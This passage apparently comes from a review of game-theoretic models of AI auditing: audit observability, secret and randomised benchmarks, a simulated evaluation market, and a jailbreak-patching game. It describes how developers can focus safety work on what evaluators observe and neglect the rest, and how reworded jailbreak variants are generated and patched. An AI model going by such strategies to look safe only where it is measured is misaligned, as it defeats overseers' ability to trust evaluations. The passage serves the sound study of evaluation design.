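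The developer responds by choosing mitigation $m_j$ in each area, which leaves harm $g_j(h_j, m_j)$, written $g_j$. Each further unit of mitigation costs more than the last and removes less harm, and the developer can spend at most $B$.

### Three different totals

Burnat and Davidson add up the remaining harm in three ways.

| Total | Formula | Role in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Audit exposure | $\sum_j \eta_j\, g_j$ | The developer minimises this plus its mitigation costs |
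| True residual harm | $\sum_j w_j\, g_j$ | Society bears this |
| Observability gap | $\sum_j w_j (1-\eta_j)\, g_j$ | The evaluator minimises this |

Here $w_j$ is again the social importance of harm $j$. The gap equals true harm minus $\sum_j w_j \eta_j g_j$, the harm the audit observes, weighted by social importance.

The evaluator can therefore improve its score either by getting the developer to remove harm or by observing more of the harm that remains. Observing more harm helps the public only if somebody acts on the finding. In the example of two areas and one test, the developer fixed, before release, whatever the test found, so the public avoided that harm. Burnat and Davidson's game ends once the developer has chosen its mitigation, so nobody repairs the harm the evaluator observes.

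### The developer's reply

To find the developer's best response, take its loss from one area, $\eta_j g_j(h_j, m_j) + c_j(m_j)$, where $c_j$ is the cost of mitigation there. One more unit of mitigation lowers exposure by $\eta_j \rho_j$, where $\rho_j$ is the harm that the unit removes, and raises the cost by $c_j'(m_j)$. The developer stops when the two are equal. If the hard limit $B$ also binds, money spent in one area is no longer available for another, and a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ (unrelated to Wang and Huang's) measures what that scarcity is worth. The condition, for every area with some mitigation, is

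$$\frac{\eta_j\,\rho_j}{c_j'(m_j)} = 1+\lambda.$$

The mitigation an area receives does not depend on its importance $w_j$. Two areas with the same baseline harm, costs and observability get the same mitigation even if failures would kill people in one and only annoy them in the other.

The examples use residual harm $h_j e^{-m_j}$ and cost $m_j^2/2$. The condition then becomes

$$m_j e^{m_j} = \frac{\eta_j h_j}{1+\lambda}.$$

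The left side rises with $m_j$, so if two areas have the same baseline harm, the developer does more work in the more observable one and leaves more harm in the other. The developer does no work in an area with $\eta_j = 0$.

The spending limit determines whether the developer takes work away from hidden areas or just never does much there. Suppose two areas have a baseline harm of 10 each, the limit is 1, and the evaluator observes both with $\eta = 0.2$. The developer spends about 0.73, and the harm left is 4.26 in each area. The evaluator then raises $\eta$ to 0.6 in area 1 and leaves it at 0.2 in area 2. The developer hits its limit, and to do more in area 1 it cuts back in area 2, where the harm rises to 4.98. With a large enough limit, the harm in area 2 would have stayed at 4.26. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's $k$ in another form, since better measurement of one task hurts the other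 only if both draw on the same limited time or money.

### An example with three areas

In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, each of the three areas has a baseline harm of 1, but harm in area 1 is three times as important as harm in the others. The total privacy budget is 3, every $\kappa_j$ is 1, and the developer can spend up to 1.5. The table compares an even split with a policy that favours area 1. Where a cell has three numbers, they refer to areas 1, 2 and 3.

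| | Even split | Favouring area 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up shares | 1/3 each | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Privacy budgets | 1 each | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Observability | 0.211 each | 0.546, 0.052, 0.052 |
| Mitigation | 0.177 each | 0.375, 0.049, 0.049 |
| Residual harm | 0.838 each | 0.687, 0.952, 0.952 |
| Audit exposure | 0.530 | 0.474 |
| True residual harm | 4.191 | 3.966 |
| Observability gap | 3.308 | 2.742 |

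Under the second policy, the developer doubles its work in area 1 and nearly abandons the other two. The observability gap falls by about 17%, but true harm falls by only about 5%. The gap shrinks by 0.57, of which 0.23 comes from less harm and 0.34 from better observation of the remaining harm. An evaluator who reported the 17% as a safety gain would overstate the gain by a factor of about three. Without the importance weights, total harm rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59, so the policy is an improvement only if area 1 matters more than the other two.

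The developer spends very little under either policy, about 0.05 with the even split and 0.07 with the other, out of an allowed 1.5. A developer who weighed harm as society does, and still counted its own costs, would spend 0.87 and leave true harm of about 2.18. So most of the avoidable harm in this example arises because the developer loses little when the audit exposes a harm, and the division of testing effort matters less. If the developer lost five times as much per unit of exposure, true harm would fall to about 2.78 with testing still split evenly. Once the developer has reached its spending limit, however, increasing that loss equally in every area changes nothing, and increasing it in one area takes work from the others.

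The evaluator could do better than the policy that favours area 1 by putting all its follow-up and all its privacy budget into that area, which would make observability there 0.95. The developer would then do nothing in areas 2 and 3, yet the gap would fall to about 2.09 and true harm to about 3.73, both well below the figures in the table.

Two features of the model produce this odd recommendation. The model calculates observability as a mathematical product, so spreading both resources across areas wastes them. An area with a third of each reaches only 0.21, less than a quarter of what it reaches with all of both. The model also assumes that harm in an ignored area can't rise above its baseline. Areas 2 and 3 were already at 0.952, so abandoning them raises the harm in each by less than 0.05. A real developer who learned that nobody would ever look at an area might do worse than that, perhaps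 by removing safeguards that slow the product down. An evaluator who suspects this should keep some coverage in every area, even where the formula assigns none.

### When the developer's reply makes things worse

The developer's reply is not always harmful. If the audit observes best what matters most, moving work toward the visible areas is what society would want. Burnat and Davidson prove that the reply enlarges the gap in one special case, which has these conditions:

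- There are two areas with the same baseline harm $h > 0$.
- Residual harm is $h e^{-m}$ and the cost of mitigation is $m^2/2$ in both.
- The audit policy is fixed and observes area 1 better, with $0 < \eta_2 < \eta_1 < 1$.
- The developer's best response does some work in both areas and uses up the whole limit $B$.
- Unobserved harm counts at least as much in area 2 as in area 1: writing $u_j = w_j(1-\eta_j)$, we have $u_2 \ge u_1 > 0$.

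A developer who ignores the audit and divides the same total spending equally among the areas achieves mitigation of $\sqrt{B}$ in each. Under these conditions, the observability gap is strictly larger with the strategic developer than with this one.

The proof has three steps. First, the developer does more work in area 1 because it is more observable, and since both developers spend the same total, $m_1 > \sqrt{B} > m_2$. Compared with equal spending, harm is therefore lower in area 1 and higher in area 2. Second, for the same total spending, the rise in area 2 is larger than the fall in area 1, because extra work costs more and removes less harm in an area that has already had a lot of it. Third, the condition on $u_j$ gives the larger change at least as much weight as the smaller one, so the weighted sum goes up.

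The earlier example with baseline harms of 10, observability of 0.6 and 0.2, and a limit of 1 meets these conditions if the two areas are equally important. The strategic developer leaves harm of 2.92 in area 1 and 4.98 in area 2, while equal spending would leave 3.68 in each. Total true harm is therefore 7.90 instead of 7.36, and the gap between true and observed harm is 5.15 instead of 4.41.

If area 1 matters five times as much as area 2, the last condition fails, and the strategic developer produces a smaller gap than the one who ignores the audit (9.8 instead of 10.3) and less true harm (19.6 instead of 22.1). In this example, the strategic developer's gap is smaller whenever area 1 is more than about 3.4 times as important as area 2. The condition stops holding at a ratio of 2, but the strategic developer still produces the larger gap at ratios between 2 and about 3.4, so the condition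 is sufficient but not necessary for the strategic response to widen the gap.

An earlier version of the paper stated the theorem for any number of areas and many kinds of cost, but Burnat and Davidson narrowed it because of a counterexample. The narrower theorem supports the claim that announced differences in observability can increase undetected harm, but it doesn't show whether they do so in a particular audit. To determine that, an evaluator needs to know whether the areas it observes poorly are also the ones that matter.

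### Testing in proportion to harm

Burnat and Davidson show with a simple counterexample that auditing hardest where baseline harm is greatest, a natural rule for a regulator, can fail. Two equally important areas each have a baseline harm of 1, and the total privacy budget is 2. Auditing in proportion to harm gives each area half of the follow-up and a privacy budget of 1. The areas differ only in how quickly their statistics become informative, with $\kappa_1 = 2$ and $\kappa_2 = 1$.

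With equal budgets, the first statistic has informativeness 0.86 and the second 0.63. The first has already gained most of what it can from its budget, so a small increase adds informativeness at a rate of 0.27 per unit, compared with 0.37 for the second. Extra observability also helps more where there is less of it, partly because the developer has done less work there and so responds more. Moving some budget from area 1 to area 2 therefore shrinks the gap, so the harm-proportional rule is not optimal.

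The error is small in this case. With the follow-up shares held fixed, the best split of the privacy budget is roughly 0.87 and 1.13, which lowers the gap by half a percent, from about 0.948 to 0.943. The rule ignores how important each area is, so it can do worse when importance differs between areas. In the three-area example, every baseline harm is 1, so auditing in proportion to harm splits audits evenly. This leaves a gap of 3.308, when 2.742 was easily available. Burnat and Davidson also propose an algorithm for finding better divisions.

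### What the game assumes about the developer

A company that misjudges its costs, or can't move specialists between problems within a few weeks, will respond less than the perfectly calculating developer in this single-round game. A company that faces the same audit every year may learn to respond more. Tests so far have used only simulated developers, so the model's numbers don't predict what any company will do.

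The model also simplifies by making each statistic's informativeness depend only on the privacy budget, although a large harm is easier to detect through noise than a small one. Burnat and Davidson set informativeness using a reference level of harm, but the harm that remained in their simulations often differed greatly from that level. If informativeness also depended on the remaining harm, mitigation would make that harm both smaller and harder to detect. The developer would then have more reason to do safety work than in the current model, though partly for the wrong reason, because the work would also help it avoid detection.

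They also assume that a regulator or a trusted service adds the noise and releases the statistics, so the developer can change only its mitigation. If the developer could set the noise itself, its best response in this model would be to make every statistic useless, which would bring its exposure to zero, and do no mitigation.

### Evidence from face recognition and advertising

Real companies seem to improve most where someone is checking. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested face-analysis software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier public audits had shown that Microsoft's and Amazon's products misjudged gender more often for women with darker skin, and both companies had then released new versions. Nobody had publicly audited Clarifai. The table shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best- and worst-served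 groups by gender and skin type.

| | Gender (publicly audited for Microsoft and Amazon) | Age (not audited) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.25 | 29.47 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 29.10 |
| Clarifai | 19.10 | 11.21 |

Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. Estimating age is harder, and all three products were worst at it, which could explain a larger gap there, but Clarifai's gap was larger for gender than for age. The comparison is also small, with three companies and 20 celebrities in each group. It can't show whether Microsoft and Amazon moved work away from age estimation or never did much on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument against strong incentives applies only if the companies moved work away, and checking that would require the age results from before the first audits.

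A later case involves an audit with differential privacy. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US government by agreeing to change how it delivers housing ads. For each ad, Meta compares the people who saw it with the people who could have seen it, by gender and estimated race. The difference, called variance in the settlement, is the share of showings that would have to move between groups for the two to match. For example, 81% of housing ads shown at least 1,000 times must have a variance by race of no more than 10%. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which have no targets under the settlement.

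Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, bought pairs of identical ads and labelled one of each pair as a housing ad, which switches on Meta's mitigation system. In all 18 comparisons, variance by race was above 10% without the label and below 10% with it. They then ran one ad for a hair product under housing, job and credit labels. Black users received 43–44% of the showings under the housing label and 55–60% under the job and credit labels, close to the 60–65% without any label. Variance for the job and credit versions stayed above 10%.

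This is close to what Burnat and Davidson's condition predicts, since the company, the ad and the software framework were the same and the legal requirement differed. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one ad shown to three audiences. Technical reasons may also explain why Meta was slower to adapt the system to other kinds of ads.

Even for housing ads, the settlement measures how many times an ad is shown, not how many people see it. Imana and colleagues point out that an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance by gender. In their experiments, switching on Meta's system reduced the average number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. The outside reviewer that checks Meta's compliance receives no information about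 costs. The loss was avoidable, because another method that Imana and colleagues tested, which split an ad's budget between groups, reached more people at a lower cost than Meta's system.

The settlement also lets Meta choose which ads to improve, because every ad above the minimum size counts equally. Using about 33,000 political ads as a stand-in, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company allowed to exempt 19% of its ads could leave out 79% of all showings by exempting the largest ones. They present this as a possibility under the terms and don't claim that Meta does it.

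Meta adds the privacy noise itself, both inside the system and in the data it sends to the reviewer, and it has not told the reviewer what privacy budget it uses. Nothing in the study suggests that Meta chose the noise to hide anything. But the reviewer, which Meta pays, mostly recalculates the results from Meta's noisy totals. If an outsider's measurements disagreed, Meta could attribute the difference to the noise. The Justice Department said court oversight would run until 27 June 2026. Burnat and Davidson's analysis would apply to an audit like this one only if the regulator, or someone it trusts, set the privacy budget and added the noise.

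## Private and randomly chosen tests

A developer must know what an evaluator measures to shift its safety work toward it. Evaluators can try to prevent this shift by keeping part of the test secret or choosing it at random. This can make the developer work on a wider range of problems, but only if the developer has the right beliefs about the test.

### What each side knows

Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model an evaluator who knows less than the developer. A task in their model is any way of scoring an AI system, from a single question to the average over a large benchmark. The universe $F$ contains every task that matters. Each task $f$ has a social relevance $\mu(f)$, such as how often people meet it in real use, and these relevances add up to 1. If the developer trains model $\theta$, that model scores $f(\theta)$ on task $f$, and the benefit to society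 is the weighted average

$$u(\theta) = \sum_{f \in F} \mu(f)\, f(\theta).$$

The evaluator and the developer each know only some of the tasks in $F$, and the tasks they know may overlap. A developer may run in-house safety tests that no outsider has heard of, and some tasks may be unknown to both.

The game is a leader-follower game with three steps. First, the evaluator publishes a scoring rule and a method for choosing tasks, which may involve a random draw, but can keep the pool of tasks private. The developer then trains a model to maximize its expected score under that rule and method. Finally, the evaluator chooses the tasks and publishes the score.

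In this game every score is accurate and the developer improves at the tasks on the test, but harm comes from the tasks it neglects. Leaked questions are a different problem, because a developer that memorises the answers gets a score that overstates its model's ability.

Truong and colleagues prove that if the evaluator's tasks leave out any part of $F$, no fixed published test is always best for society. For any such test and any model that does not get the top score on it, one can add a task outside the test on which that model does so well that it becomes the best model for society. The developer still trains for the top score, so it builds a different model.

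The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, but not that it usually does. If training for the published tasks also improves performance on the others, publishing the test may not make society worse off. A random test fails in the same construction if the developer doesn't expect the added task. Any advantage of a random test must therefore come from what the developer expects.

### Drawing a single task

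In the simplest random design, the evaluator draws one task uniformly at random from its pool and publishes the model's score on it. Let $q(f)$ be the probability the developer assigns to task $f$ being drawn. The developer then trains the model that maximises $\sum_f q(f) f(\theta)$. If $q$ happens to equal $\mu$, this also maximises the benefit to society, even if the evaluator knows only a small part of $F$.

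Usually $q$ and $\mu$ differ. The total variation distance between them is

$$\mathrm{TV}(\mu, q) = \tfrac12 \sum_{f} |\mu(f) - q(f)|,$$

which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no task in common. Truong and colleagues prove that society's regret, the gap between the best possible $u$ and the $u$ it gets, is at most

$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, q),$$

where $B$ is the largest difference between any two models on any one task.

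Regret cannot exceed $B$, because it is an average of differences that are each at most $B$. The bound is therefore informative only if the distance is below 1/4. Suppose $F$ has 100 equally relevant tasks, and the developer expects the evaluator to have only 75 of them. The distance is then 1/4, so the bound is uninformative.

A more careful version of the argument halves the bound. Let $d(f)$ be the amount by which society's best model beats the developer's model on task $f$. The developer chose the best model under its own belief $q$, so the average of $d$ under $q$ is at most zero. Regret is the average of $d$ under $\mu$, so it is at most $\sum_f (\mu(f) - q(f))\, d(f)$. Since $|d(f)| \le B$, this sum is at most $2B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, q)$. Regret can never exceed $B$, so the new bound is informative when $\mathrm{TV}(\mu, q)$ is below 1/2.

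Even the tighter bound is hard to satisfy for rare disasters. If society gives a task a relevance of 0.3 because failure would be catastrophic, and the developer puts the chance of being tested on it at 0.05, that task alone makes the distance at least 0.25. The developer has to expect the test to reflect both which failures are possible and how much each one matters.

### Why the developer must overestimate the evaluator

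Suppose a developer cares only about its expected score and knows every task in the evaluator's pool, but not which one the evaluator will draw. Its expected score is its average over the pool. It would get the same average if the evaluator tested every task, so drawing one at random doesn't change how the developer trains its model.

Truong and colleagues therefore also need the developer to know of tasks that the evaluator doesn't have, and to think that the evaluator might have them. The random draw then rewards work on more tasks than any published test could.

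The next table shows how much depends on this belief. The evaluator has 60 of 100 equally relevant tasks, and the developer thinks each task it expects is equally likely to come up.

| What the developer expects | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|
| Only 30 of the evaluator's 60 tasks | $0.70B$ |
| Exactly those 60 tasks | $0.40B$ |
| Those 60 and 30 others | $0.10B$ |
| All 100 tasks | 0 |

Publishing the pool would limit regret to $0.40B$. Secrecy lowers that limit only if the developer thinks the pool is broader than it is. If the developer thinks the pool is narrower than it is, secrecy raises the limit, and the evaluator should announce which kinds of task it tests while keeping the individual questions private.

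Secret tests also cannot make a developer prepare for a task it has never thought of. Truong and colleagues argue that developers have recently been well informed about new capabilities, and point to OpenAI's investment in benchmarks such as FrontierMath. But a developer that knows about a task may still doubt that outside evaluators will test it, especially if it has watched them struggle with a three-day testing window.

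### When uncertainty itself changes behaviour

A random draw from a known list can still affect how a risk-averse developer behaves. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for civil service jobs should not know which part of the syllabus their test would cover, so that they would study all of it. Critics of hospital targets in England's National Health Service later made a similar case for random assessment. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when this reasoning holds.

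One extension of Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model gives an employee two tasks. A unit of effort is $\lambda$ times as burdensome on one task as on the other, and only the employee knows which task is easier. The employer wants effort on both. If it publishes fixed rates of pay for each task, no set of rates or menu of contracts gets both types of employee to work on both tasks. Paying extra for task 2 would balance the work of an employee who finds task 2 harder, but the extra pay is even more attractive to one who finds it easier.

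The opaque contract uses a coin toss. The employer pays a rate $\beta$ for one task and $k\beta$ for the other, where $k$ is less than 1, and the employee finds out which is which only after doing the work. An employee who neglected one task would then face a gamble, and can reduce the gamble by working more evenly. If the employee does some of both, the difference in effort between the cheap task and the expensive one is

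$$\frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)} \ln\frac{\lambda - k}{1 - k\lambda},$$

where $r$ measures the employee's aversion to risk.

Suppose $\lambda = 1.2$, $\beta = 1$ and $k = 0$, so the employer pays for only one of the two tasks. With $r = 4$, the employee puts 0.23 units of effort into the easier task and 0.19 into the other. With $r = 1$, these become 0.31 and 0.12. Below about $r = 0.4$, the employee does only the easier task, and the coin toss has no benefit.

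The employer also has to pay a risk-averse employee more to accept the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent contract is better if the employer knows which task the employee prefers, if the employee isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. The opaque contract is better in some other cases, for example if the employee's hidden preference is slight and the employer strongly wants both tasks done.

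The developer in Truong and colleagues' game maximises its expected score, so it is risk-neutral, like an employee with $r = 0$. Their design works by widening the range of tests the developer expects, whereas Ederer and colleagues' contract works by making neglect risky, even when the employee knows every possible outcome of the draw. A company that takes many tests a year, with little depending on any one of them, is probably close to risk-neutral. If one surprise test can delay a flagship release, Ederer and colleagues' model seems more realistic, and a random draw from a published list may then be enough. But that company also has a reason to avoid the risk by declining the test, and it may do so, because an evaluator that depends on voluntary access pays no wage that it could raise to compensate.

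### Less noise, more leakage

A score from a single task is a poor guide for anyone choosing between models. If the evaluator draws $k$ tasks from a pool of $N$ and averages the results, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\cdot\frac{N-k}{N-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's scores across the pool. When $k$ is small compared with $N$, this is close to $\sigma^2/k$, so four times as many tasks halve the typical error.

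Each task also tells the developer something about the pool. In the repeated version of the game, the evaluator draws $k$ tasks every round and the developer sees which ones they were. After $t$ rounds it has seen $m = kt$ tasks. Truong and colleagues assume that its belief is then a mixture, with weight $m/(m+|F|)$ on the frequencies it has observed and the rest on its starting belief, where $|F|$ is the number of tasks in the universe. They also assume that the starting belief was ideal, equal to $\mu$. The distance from $\mu$ is therefore at most $m/(m+|F|)$, and regret is at most

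$$\frac{4Bm}{m+|F|}.$$

With 1,000 tasks in the universe and 10 tasks a round, the developer has seen 100 tasks after ten rounds, and the bound is about $0.36B$. The bound exceeds $B$ after 34 rounds, when the developer has seen 340 tasks, about a third of the universe's size. The next table shows the tradeoff after ten rounds for a pool that also has 1,000 tasks, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points in the model's scores across tasks.

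| Tasks per round | Typical error in the score | Bound on regret after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | $0.04B$ |
| 10 | 6.3 points | $0.36B$ |
| 30 | 3.6 points | $0.92B$ |
| 100 | 1.9 points | uninformative |

The tighter argument halves these bounds too, to $0.18B$ after ten rounds of ten tasks, and keeps them informative for 100 rounds.

Regret need not rise with the bound. If the evaluator's pool already reflects what matters, a developer who learns the pool perfectly will still train the right model. The speed of the leak is also an assumption. The formula includes $|F|$ because Truong and colleagues treat the developer's starting belief as equivalent to $|F|$ observations. If it were equivalent to only 100, the bound would become uninformative after four rounds of ten tasks.

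An evaluator could slow the leak by publishing scores without the tasks, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still read the questions as they arrive, unless the evaluator hides them cryptographically. Information also leaks when the developer notices which kinds of task keep coming up, even if it doesn't patch the individual failures that a test reveals.

### Adding the tasks that were missing

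Some benchmarks regularly replace their questions, such as LiveBench, which updates its tasks monthly using recent information. This makes memorising answers less useful, but if the new questions test the same mix of abilities, the developer can still learn the mix. Truong and colleagues argue that the evaluator has to find out what it has missed and change the mix accordingly.

In their model, the evaluator finds one gap each round and is more likely to find a large gap than a small one. It then adds tasks at and around that gap. If $\pi_t$ is the evaluator's mix of tasks in round $t$ and $g_t$ is the new group of tasks, then

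$$\pi_t = (1-\rho)\,\pi_{t-1} + \rho\, g_t,$$

where the correction rate $\rho$ is the share of the mix that the evaluator replaces each round. Reports of harm from users could supply the gaps. If users run into tasks at random and complain more often about worse failures, complaints will point to gaps in just the proportions that the model requires. The evaluator could also review its coverage of languages or types of reasoning, or check whether rankings change when it uses different subsets of its tasks.

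Correction shrinks the original bias. At $\rho = 0.1$, 35% of it is left after ten rounds and 4% after thirty. Correction also changes the mix, so the developer's old observations go out of date. With ten tasks a round, they are worth at most $k/\rho = 100$ current ones, so the bound on regret stays at or below $0.36B$ however long the game lasts. Once the mix matches $\mu$, the evaluator no longer needs to keep it secret, because a developer who knew it exactly would train for what society needs.

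The match may never be perfect, because if each addition covers only a narrow group of tasks, the mix overshoots on some tasks and leaves gaps in others. The model also assumes the evaluator can recognise gaps and build good tests for them, which takes time. According to Truong and colleagues, HELM, a large public benchmark project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year. Complaints are an especially poor guide to dangers such as help with biological weapons, because the people who get that help won't report it.

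### The MMLU-Pro experiment

Truong and colleagues test the theory on tasks derived from real data, with a simulated evaluator and developer. They start with the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A statistical model reduces the right and wrong answers to eight underlying skills and estimates how much each question depends on each skill. The simulations use a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knows about four of the eight skills, and 90 of the tasks depend only on those four.

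In the model, the squares of the developer's eight skill levels can add up to at most 1, so improving one skill leaves less for the others. Suppose, as a simplified case, that each task needs only one skill and all eight matter equally. A developer who trains them evenly reaches 0.354 in each, so the average over all tasks is also 0.354. A developer who trains only the four published skills reaches 0.5 in each of those and 0 in the rest. The published score rises from 0.354 to 0.5, while the benefit to society falls from 0.354 to 0.25.

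In the one-round simulations, publishing more of the evaluator's 90 tasks didn't solve this problem, because none of those tasks involved the hidden skills. With a single secret task, a developer came close to the best possible outcome if it knew of nearly all eight skills and had enough sample tasks of its own to train on. Developers with broad knowledge but few samples, or many samples of few skills, did much less well.

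The repeated simulations ran for 200 rounds, with up to 64 tasks a round and correction rates from 0 to 0.2. Without correction, regret grew steadily, and faster when the evaluator drew more tasks. With correction, it rose and then fell. Total regret ranged from less than 0.1 to more than 7, and was highest when the evaluator drew many tasks and corrected slowly or not at all. Truong and colleagues observe that many benchmarks work this way by default, because their owners publish everything and rarely update it.

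They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, which balances noise against leakage. It gives about 10 tasks at a correction rate of 0.01 and about 12 at a rate of 0.1, while the best numbers in the simulations were 3 and 34. The gap between 12 and 34 matters little because a wide range of task numbers gave nearly the same result, but the formula is still only a rough guide. It also adds the variance of the score to the loss to society with equal weight, and a real evaluator would have to decide how to weigh them.

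The experiment supports the theory's logic more than its relevance to real companies. Truong and colleagues chose the simulated developer's belief about the tests, which covered every skill it knew about. The proposal depends on whether real developers expect outsiders to test everything that the developers know how to test themselves, and 48 systems' answers to exam questions can't show whether they do.

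### A simulated market

A second project, which shares three authors with the first, studies a whole market that uses private tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers over 40 months. Each company's AI has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent, and each of 13 benchmarks is a set of weights on those six areas. The companies see scores but never the exact weights, and each month they divide their budgets between research, safety and product work.

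Dave and colleagues ran the simulation in two ways. In one, language models made the decisions for the companies, funders and regulator, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 used in ten runs for each testing policy. In the other, fixed rules made the decisions, in 50 runs for each policy. The main outcome was the gap between a benchmark's published score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark best matches.

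When all 13 benchmarks went from public to private in the language-model runs, the gap narrowed on ten of them. It widened on the other three, which tested instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning, and did so in all ten runs. With fixed rules, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks.

The reason is that a private benchmark in this simulation weights the six areas somewhat differently from its public version. The clinical benchmark mainly tests knowledge, but its private version gives more weight to reasoning, which the companies had developed further. Suppose an AI has a level of 0.7 in reasoning and 0.5 in knowledge. Moving a tenth of the weight from knowledge to reasoning raises its score by 0.02, though the AI is no more useful to a doctor. When Dave and colleagues kept the public weights and made only the reporting private, the gap did not consistently widen or narrow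 on any benchmark.

This result doesn't contradict Truong and colleagues, because it mostly concerns a different effect. In the fixed-rule runs, at least 93% of the change came from scoring the same abilities with different weights, and the companies' abilities ended up almost the same under either policy. Truong and colleagues' argument is about the developer training a different model, which the simulation hardly tests, partly because companies following fixed rules can't notice that a benchmark is private. The language models did notice, and often wrote about the delay in private results, but Dave and colleagues didn't separate the two effects in those runs.

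The simulation is a useful warning that a secret test can measure the wrong thing, just as a public one can, and that outsiders will find the error harder to spot. An evaluator who builds a private version of a safety test should check that it still rewards the ability it is supposed to measure, for instance by asking outside experts to review the questions in confidence.

Simulated results are weaker evidence than observations because they follow from the assumptions built into the program. Dave and colleagues set the public and private weights by hand and calculated customers' satisfaction from a formula. More runs reduce the effect of chance but can't correct a wrong weight. Agreement between the language models and the fixed rules adds little support, because both used the same scoring system. The results also changed with the set-up. When the opening set of benchmarks included one on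 specialist knowledge, the clinical and legal gaps no longer widened in the fixed-rule runs. When only the needs of safety-focused customers were counted, four of the 13 benchmarks switched between narrowing and widening.

Dave and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses and say they don't predict how any real market would behave. They chose a simulation because nobody can observe an AI's true ability directly, and nobody can rerun a real market with the same benchmarks under a different policy. A real leaderboard that switched to private tests would still be better evidence of how companies respond, even though other things would change at the same time.

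Some evidence supports keeping individual questions private. Dave and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Haimes and colleagues, who wrote new questions to match those in public benchmarks and found that some models' public scores were inflated by as much as 16 percentage points. This doesn't show whether developers train more broadly when they don't know which kinds of task to expect.

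## Repeated testing when developers patch the failures found

If the evaluator reports the cases that failed, the developer can train the model on them, and the evaluator can then alter those cases and test again. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia-Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) models this exchange for jailbreaks. The developer, called the trainer in the paper, repairs the model by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small set of examples.

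### Turning one failure into many

An evaluator who finds one failure can usually produce related ones, for instance by rewording the request or asking for the answer in another format. Wang and colleagues treat these changes as a mathematical group, which is a set of transformations where doing one after another always gives a member of the set, and every transformation has another that undoes it. All the test cases a group can produce from one starting case form that case's orbit. They argue that a benchmark should be a whole orbit rather than a fixed list of prompts.

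The developer has transformations too. It uses them to make extra training examples from each reported failure, which machine learning researchers call data augmentation. A round of the game goes as follows:

1. The evaluator sends a set of cases, $E_n$.
2. The model passes a case if it lies closer than a distance $\varepsilon$ to some example in the developer's training set, and fails it otherwise.
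3. The developer adds the cases to its training set, along with some transformed copies.

The distance $\varepsilon$ is the generalisation range, which is how far a repair reaches beyond the example the developer trained on. The miss ratio is the share of the round's cases that the model fails.

### A circle with fifteen marks

In the simplest version, the cases are points on a circle of circumference 1, and the transformations are rotations. The evaluator can rotate a case by multiples of $1/p$ of a turn, and the developer can rotate an example by multiples of $1/q$.

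When $p = 5$ and $q = 3$, every point that either side can reach lies on one of 15 equally spaced marks, numbered 0 to 14. The evaluator has five cases, at marks 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and sends one per round in that order, starting again after the fifth. The developer can rotate any example by 5 or 10 marks.

Suppose a repair reaches only points less than 1 mark away. The evaluator sends case 0 and the model fails. The developer trains on 0 and on its copies at 5 and 10, but the nearest cases, 6 and 9, are exactly 1 mark from those copies, so the repair doesn't reach them. The model fails all five cases in turn and passes for the first time in round six, when the evaluator returns to 0. The developer has had to train on every case separately, because training on the copies fixed none of them.

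Now suppose a repair reaches 1.2 marks. After the first failure, the developer adds one copy, at 5, which also fixes case 6. The model fails case 3 in the second round, and the developer adds a copy at 10, which fixes case 9. In the third round, the evaluator sends case 6 and the model passes, although it would still fail case 12. One more copy, at 13, fixes case 12 as well.

Each copy fixes cases within 2.25 marks of it, so the copy at 5 fixes cases 3 and 6, and the copy at 10 fixes cases 9 and 12. A developer who adds both copies after the first failure has fixed all five cases.

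The next table shows how these results depend on the number of copies the developer can make. "One rotation" means the developer can copy any number of examples in a round but must rotate them all by the same amount.

| Reach of a repair | First round the model passes | Rounds to fix all five: one copy per round | One rotation per round | All copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mark | 6th | 5 | 5 | 5 |
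| 1.2 marks | 3rd | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 2.25 marks | 2nd | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The critical threshold is one mark, or in general

$$\varepsilon^\star = \frac{1}{\mathrm{lcm}(p,q)},$$

where lcm is the least common multiple. At or below it, a training example fixes only the exact point where it lies. A higher threshold, 2 marks in this example, is the farthest that any of the evaluator's cases lies from the nearest copy of the first one. Above that, one failure with all its copies is enough to repair the whole orbit.

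Testing more finely doesn't always help the evaluator. The copies of one example are $1/q$ apart, so repairs that reach farther than $1/(2q)$ from each copy cover the entire circle, however many cases the evaluator has.

### Patching to pass the next test

Below the critical threshold, copies can still help if the developer's rotations match the evaluator's. Suppose both sides can rotate by multiples of $1/64$, and a repair fixes only the exact case. By the formulas of Wang and colleagues, a developer who makes every copy repairs all 64 cases in one round. It needs six rounds if it uses one rotation per round, because it can double its stock of examples each time, and 32 rounds if it makes one copy per round.

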